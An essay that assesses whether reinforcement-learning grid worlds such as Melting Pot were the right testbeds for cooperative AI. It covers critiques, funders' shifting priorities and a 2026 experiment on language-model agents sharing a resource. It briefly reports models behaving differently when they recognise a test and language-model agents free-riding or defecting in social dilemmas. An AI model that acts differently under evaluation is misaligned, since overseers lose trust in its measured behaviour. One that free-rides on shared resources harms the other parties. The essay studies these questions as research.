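Few of the people who chose these games have published an assessment of that choice. Joel Leibo, who helped create both Melting Pot and Concordia, has come closest. In 2024, Leibo and colleagues described reinforcement learning as an earlier candidate for building powerful AI that "really did seem likely" to produce agents with alien goals. But they were explaining why ideas about AI alignment needed revising, not asking whether cooperation researchers should have trained agents in grid worlds.

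Edward Hughes, Jakob Foerster and Allan Dafoe all discussed related questions in interviews in early 2025, but no verdict on the games from any of them has been found. Lewis Hammond and Jesse Clifton co-wrote the report on the Concordia contest and worked on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which cites the first Melting Pot paper on four pages. Their work on these publications does not show what they think of the earlier games.

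### Were these the wrong agents?

The main criticism of the games is that agents without language or culture were poor models of the AI systems that followed. Leibo's observation that the most powerful systems came from imitating human language supports this criticism, and Rohin Shah had suggested starting from language models as early as 2021. The criticism is strong against any attempt to predict how a commercial assistant will treat other agents. It is weaker against findings about the games' incentives, since a player in Clean Up gains by leaving the cleaning to others, whether that player is a small network, a student or a language model.

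Leibo and colleagues' complaint about hand-picked rewards also applies to Melting Pot's hand-designed co-players. But language-model experiments involve arbitrary choices too, in the wording of the prompt and the personalities it assigns.

The most damaging criticism is that the games had little contact with human data for years. Researchers were training agents in Clean Up by 2018, but Hughes, McKee and colleagues did not post their experiment with human groups until 2021. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, Hughes described a better sequence. The economist Elinor Ostrom first studied real communities, such as a Swiss village where a 1517 rule barred anyone from grazing more cows than he could feed over the winter. She then turned to laboratory experiments, because nobody can go back and suspend a village's quotas to see what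 happens. Hughes was talking about small experiments in general, but the grid-world researchers did not follow that sequence. For several years, they ran controlled experiments on artificial agents with neither fieldwork nor human participants to compare them with. The criticism does not apply to Overcooked or the learned planners, which researchers tested on people from the start.

The complaint that too much effort went into perception and movement is based more on researchers' choices than on their writing. Later users of the games shrank the images or dropped them. This is a good argument against using pixels, but the case against movement is weaker, because the difficulty of carrying out cooperation affected how much agents cooperated. Guo and colleagues kept movement when they built OpenSocialJax for language models in 2026.

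### Doubts about toy games with any agent

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli, who oversees the foundation's research grants, argues more broadly that toy dilemmas are weak evidence about advanced agents in the real world. Her examples include the original Commons Harvest and GovSim. Simple games generalise poorly, and in complicated ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.

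Her other objections concern language models. Their behaviour depends heavily on framing, and their training data probably includes descriptions of the classic games. They are also not very good at pursuing goals, so apparent cooperation may be incompetence and could falsely reassure researchers. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Agents trained from scratch avoid most of these problems. They have read nothing about the prisoner's dilemma, cannot recognise an evaluation, and keep adjusting their behaviour towards reward. Researchers can still mistake incompetence for restraint. The first Commons Harvest learners seemed restrained only until they became good at harvesting. Further training exposed the mistake, but researchers cannot run this check on a model whose weights stay fixed. Tilli does not draw this conclusion, but her argument implies that the older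 games still have a narrow use in studying how incentives affect agents that reliably pursue a goal.

She would prefer to measure specific properties, such as altruism, spite, keeping commitments and resistance to exploitation, and to study how each affects interactions between agents. Researchers would then use simulated dilemmas to check predictions. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the argument, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents, and measuring those will still require some kind of interactive test.

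### What funders now want

The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants follow the same shift. It reports giving $134,175 for the 2023 Melting Pot contest and £10,000 for a project on scaling up opponent shaping. It also reports giving $450,000 for research on cooperation and negotiation in language models, and $347,424 for measures of cooperation meant to cover both reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The amounts depend on project costs as well as priorities, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

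In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, its guidance for applicants, the Cooperative AI Foundation still accepts proposals that use reinforcement learning but asks applicants to justify why the results should apply to advanced agents in complex settings. It also warns against confusing cooperation with altruism, since few people would deploy an agent that anyone could exploit. The prosocial agents in Melting Pot had already shown this vulnerability.

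In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA in a larger programme, the *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. In the call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences asks for testbeds in which many frontier models interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory and economic constraints. It rules out "toy systems", including classic repeated games, unless applicants can credibly extend the results to realistic agents. This restriction applies to simple games between language models as well as to grid worlds.

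The funders credit stylised games and simulated societies with important progress, but the examples they cite include studies that place language models in repeated games and a simulated town. The call is therefore poor evidence of what they think of Melting Pot, though it does show what they want next. It also excludes methods for making agents more cooperative if researchers test them only on single agents or pairs, so most opponent-shaping experiments with language models would need larger groups to qualify.

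### What the games' defenders can point to

Speaking of benchmarks in general, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the foundation had found environments and benchmarks to be "high leverage" because they give competing groups a shared target. The 2023 contest shows the risk of relying on such a target, since its entrants improved a score that did not reliably measure cooperation.

He also distinguished cooperative skill from niceness. People who use an AI system to bargain for them will want it to represent their interests faithfully, so today's agreeable assistants may be a poor guide to how future AI negotiators will behave. This supports a central assumption of the grid worlds, that each agent has its own reward and must find a way to get along with others.

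The strongest defence of the games is that some of the work done with them did not depend on the type of agent. In their 2023 review, Du and colleagues listed cooperation with unfamiliar partners among the field's main challenges. Any type of agent needs to reciprocate, judge whom to trust, resist exploitation and adapt to new conventions. The Concordia contest reused Melting Pot's method of testing for these skills. But the games deserve only part of the credit, because Axelrod had tested programs against unfamiliar opponents around 1980, and the formal definition of a sequential social dilemma extended older conditions from game theory.

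In his interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Foerster described language models as poor at making decisions and taking actions, and said reinforcement learning itself would become important once language-model approaches had been saturated. AI companies turned back to it before that point, so reward-trained agents are already relevant again, though they are now first trained on a great deal of human text.

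That change raises questions that researchers could not study in grid worlds. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk a 2025 grant of £74,344 to study how models acquire goals such as spite. She is investigating whether a model is more likely to pick up such a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more examples of the behaviour.

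### Predictors without interests

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue more directly for going back to mixed-motive games, this time to train language models. The three, who work at Amazon Web Services, mainly criticize research that uses language models as stand-ins for people. They begin with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods with more computing power beat hand-built expertise. In Sutton's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, the general method did the same task as the hand-built one. They argue that social scientists who replaced hand-built agents with language models brought in a system trained for a different task, predicting text.

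A model that only predicts events gains and loses nothing from them. Cooperation is a problem only for parties whose interests can conflict, so on this view a language model can describe a dilemma accurately without facing one. Downes and colleagues accept that language models may be good enough for studying how conventions and opinions spread, but they want agents with something at stake for studying cooperation, punishment and bargaining.

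Their experiment used 540 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. In groups of four, the agents drew on a shared store for eight periods, each taking up to 36 units at a time. There were three conditions:

- The prompt described payoffs, but nothing depended on them.
- Each agent had a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 per period to keep operating, and left the game for good if the reserve ran out. It needed to take an average of 13.75 units per period to survive, since (8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75.
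- The prompt told the story of the shared store without explaining what happened to the units an agent took.

The surviving agents then stated how much they would take for each amount the others might take. When the others took little, Llama agents planned to take 30 units or more if nothing depended on it, but only about 18 if they had a reserve to maintain. Having a reserve also changed Nova's plans, by 8.8 units, but not Claude's. Depending on the model, 22 to 32 per cent of the agents with reserves took too little and went bankrupt. No agent planned to take the maximum regardless of what the others did, whereas about 30 per cent of the people in an earlier public-goods experiment were free-riders.

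Downes and colleagues admit that their environment contained no commons dilemma, which weakens this as evidence that language models lack interests. The program granted every request in full, even when the store held too little. An empty store always refilled to 30 units, so it could never collapse, and each agent's survival depended only on what it took itself. Agents could not harm one another and had nothing to free-ride on. Downes and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a test of how agents respond to lasting consequences, not of cooperation.

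The result is weak even as a hint about motives. A reserve was useful only for survival, so an agent that cared only about surviving had no need to take 36 units when 14 would do. The prompt also described a shared store that had to regenerate, and a self-interested person who believed it might have held back too. The bankruptcies are stronger evidence, because those agents failed to protect the one thing they stood to lose, but bad arithmetic could explain that as well as a lack of interests could.

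Language models can free-ride. Some reasoning models did so in the public-goods experiments of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models nearly always defected in single-round dilemmas. In OpenSocialJax, GPT-6-Luna agents free-rode on other agents' cleaning.

Downes and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that better reasoning helps a model follow the incentives in its prompt, whatever they are, without giving it interests of its own. The single-round results fit this reply, because the prompt told each model to maximise its own points. The public-goods results fit it less well, because those prompts set no goal and o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned for longer, although keeping its tokens would have earned it more. With so few runs, this is only weak evidence against the reply.

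Whether agents have interests or only follow a prompt matters less to someone worried about deployed systems than to a social scientist. If agents let a shared resource collapse, the damage is the same either way. Knowing the cause still helps with prevention, since a new instruction might be enough to change the behavior of an agent that only follows its prompt.

The paper proposes settling the question by comparing ordinary language models, models that face lasting consequences within a game, and models trained on those consequences. Suggested settings include a Melting Pot world with lasting reputations. It predicts that only the trained models will produce a human-like mix of conditional cooperators, free-riders and punishers.

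Earlier results give some reason to doubt this. When Piche and colleagues trained language models on their own rewards, every family of models became greedy. Ordinary reinforcement learners in Clean Up all stopped cleaning. Those agents had something at stake in training, yet they converged on one kind of behaviour. McKee and colleagues did get a mixture of selfish and generous agents in 2020, but only by building it in. However, none of these experiments gave agents lasting reputations, so the prediction remains untested. Downes and colleagues are also wrong to suggest that researchers have used mixed-motive environments only for evaluation. Researchers trained agents in Melting Pot's worlds from the beginning, and several teams had trained language models in social dilemmas by 2025.

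### A reasonable bet and a successful one

In 2020, researchers who wanted to study artificial agents that learned to act had good reason to use reinforcement learning, given its recent successes, even though language models later displaced it. Leibo recalls that reinforcement learning was then a serious candidate for building powerful AI, which supports this view, although he is judging a choice he helped to make.

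Some researchers also doubted at the time that the reliance on reinforcement learning would last. Shah's suggestion came within a year of the field's founding agenda, and Foerster, in Towards Data Science's *Multi-agent reinforcement learning and the future of AI*, did not think deep learning and reinforcement learning would be enough for fully general AI. The agenda itself left room for other methods. It is harder to defend how little the grid-world researchers did to protect their work against a wrong guess about future agents. Earlier and more frequent tests on people would have made the results more useful whichever kind of AI prevailed, and Carroll and colleagues had shown in 2019 that such tests were practical.

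Researchers who relied on reinforcement-learning games did not foresee the kind of agents people would deploy. Commercial agents do not learn to act from scratch in a small simulated world. The work was more useful for developing methods, because researchers could reuse the tests and some of the training techniques on language models. How useful it was remains uncertain, even to CAIF, one of the funders. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (March 2025) wrote that it was still too early to draw conclusions about the long-term impact of many of the foundation's grants.

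No one can observe what the same researchers would have achieved by starting with language models in 2020. They would have needed different games, since even in 2024 GPT-4 had trouble finding the apples on a text map of Commons Harvest.
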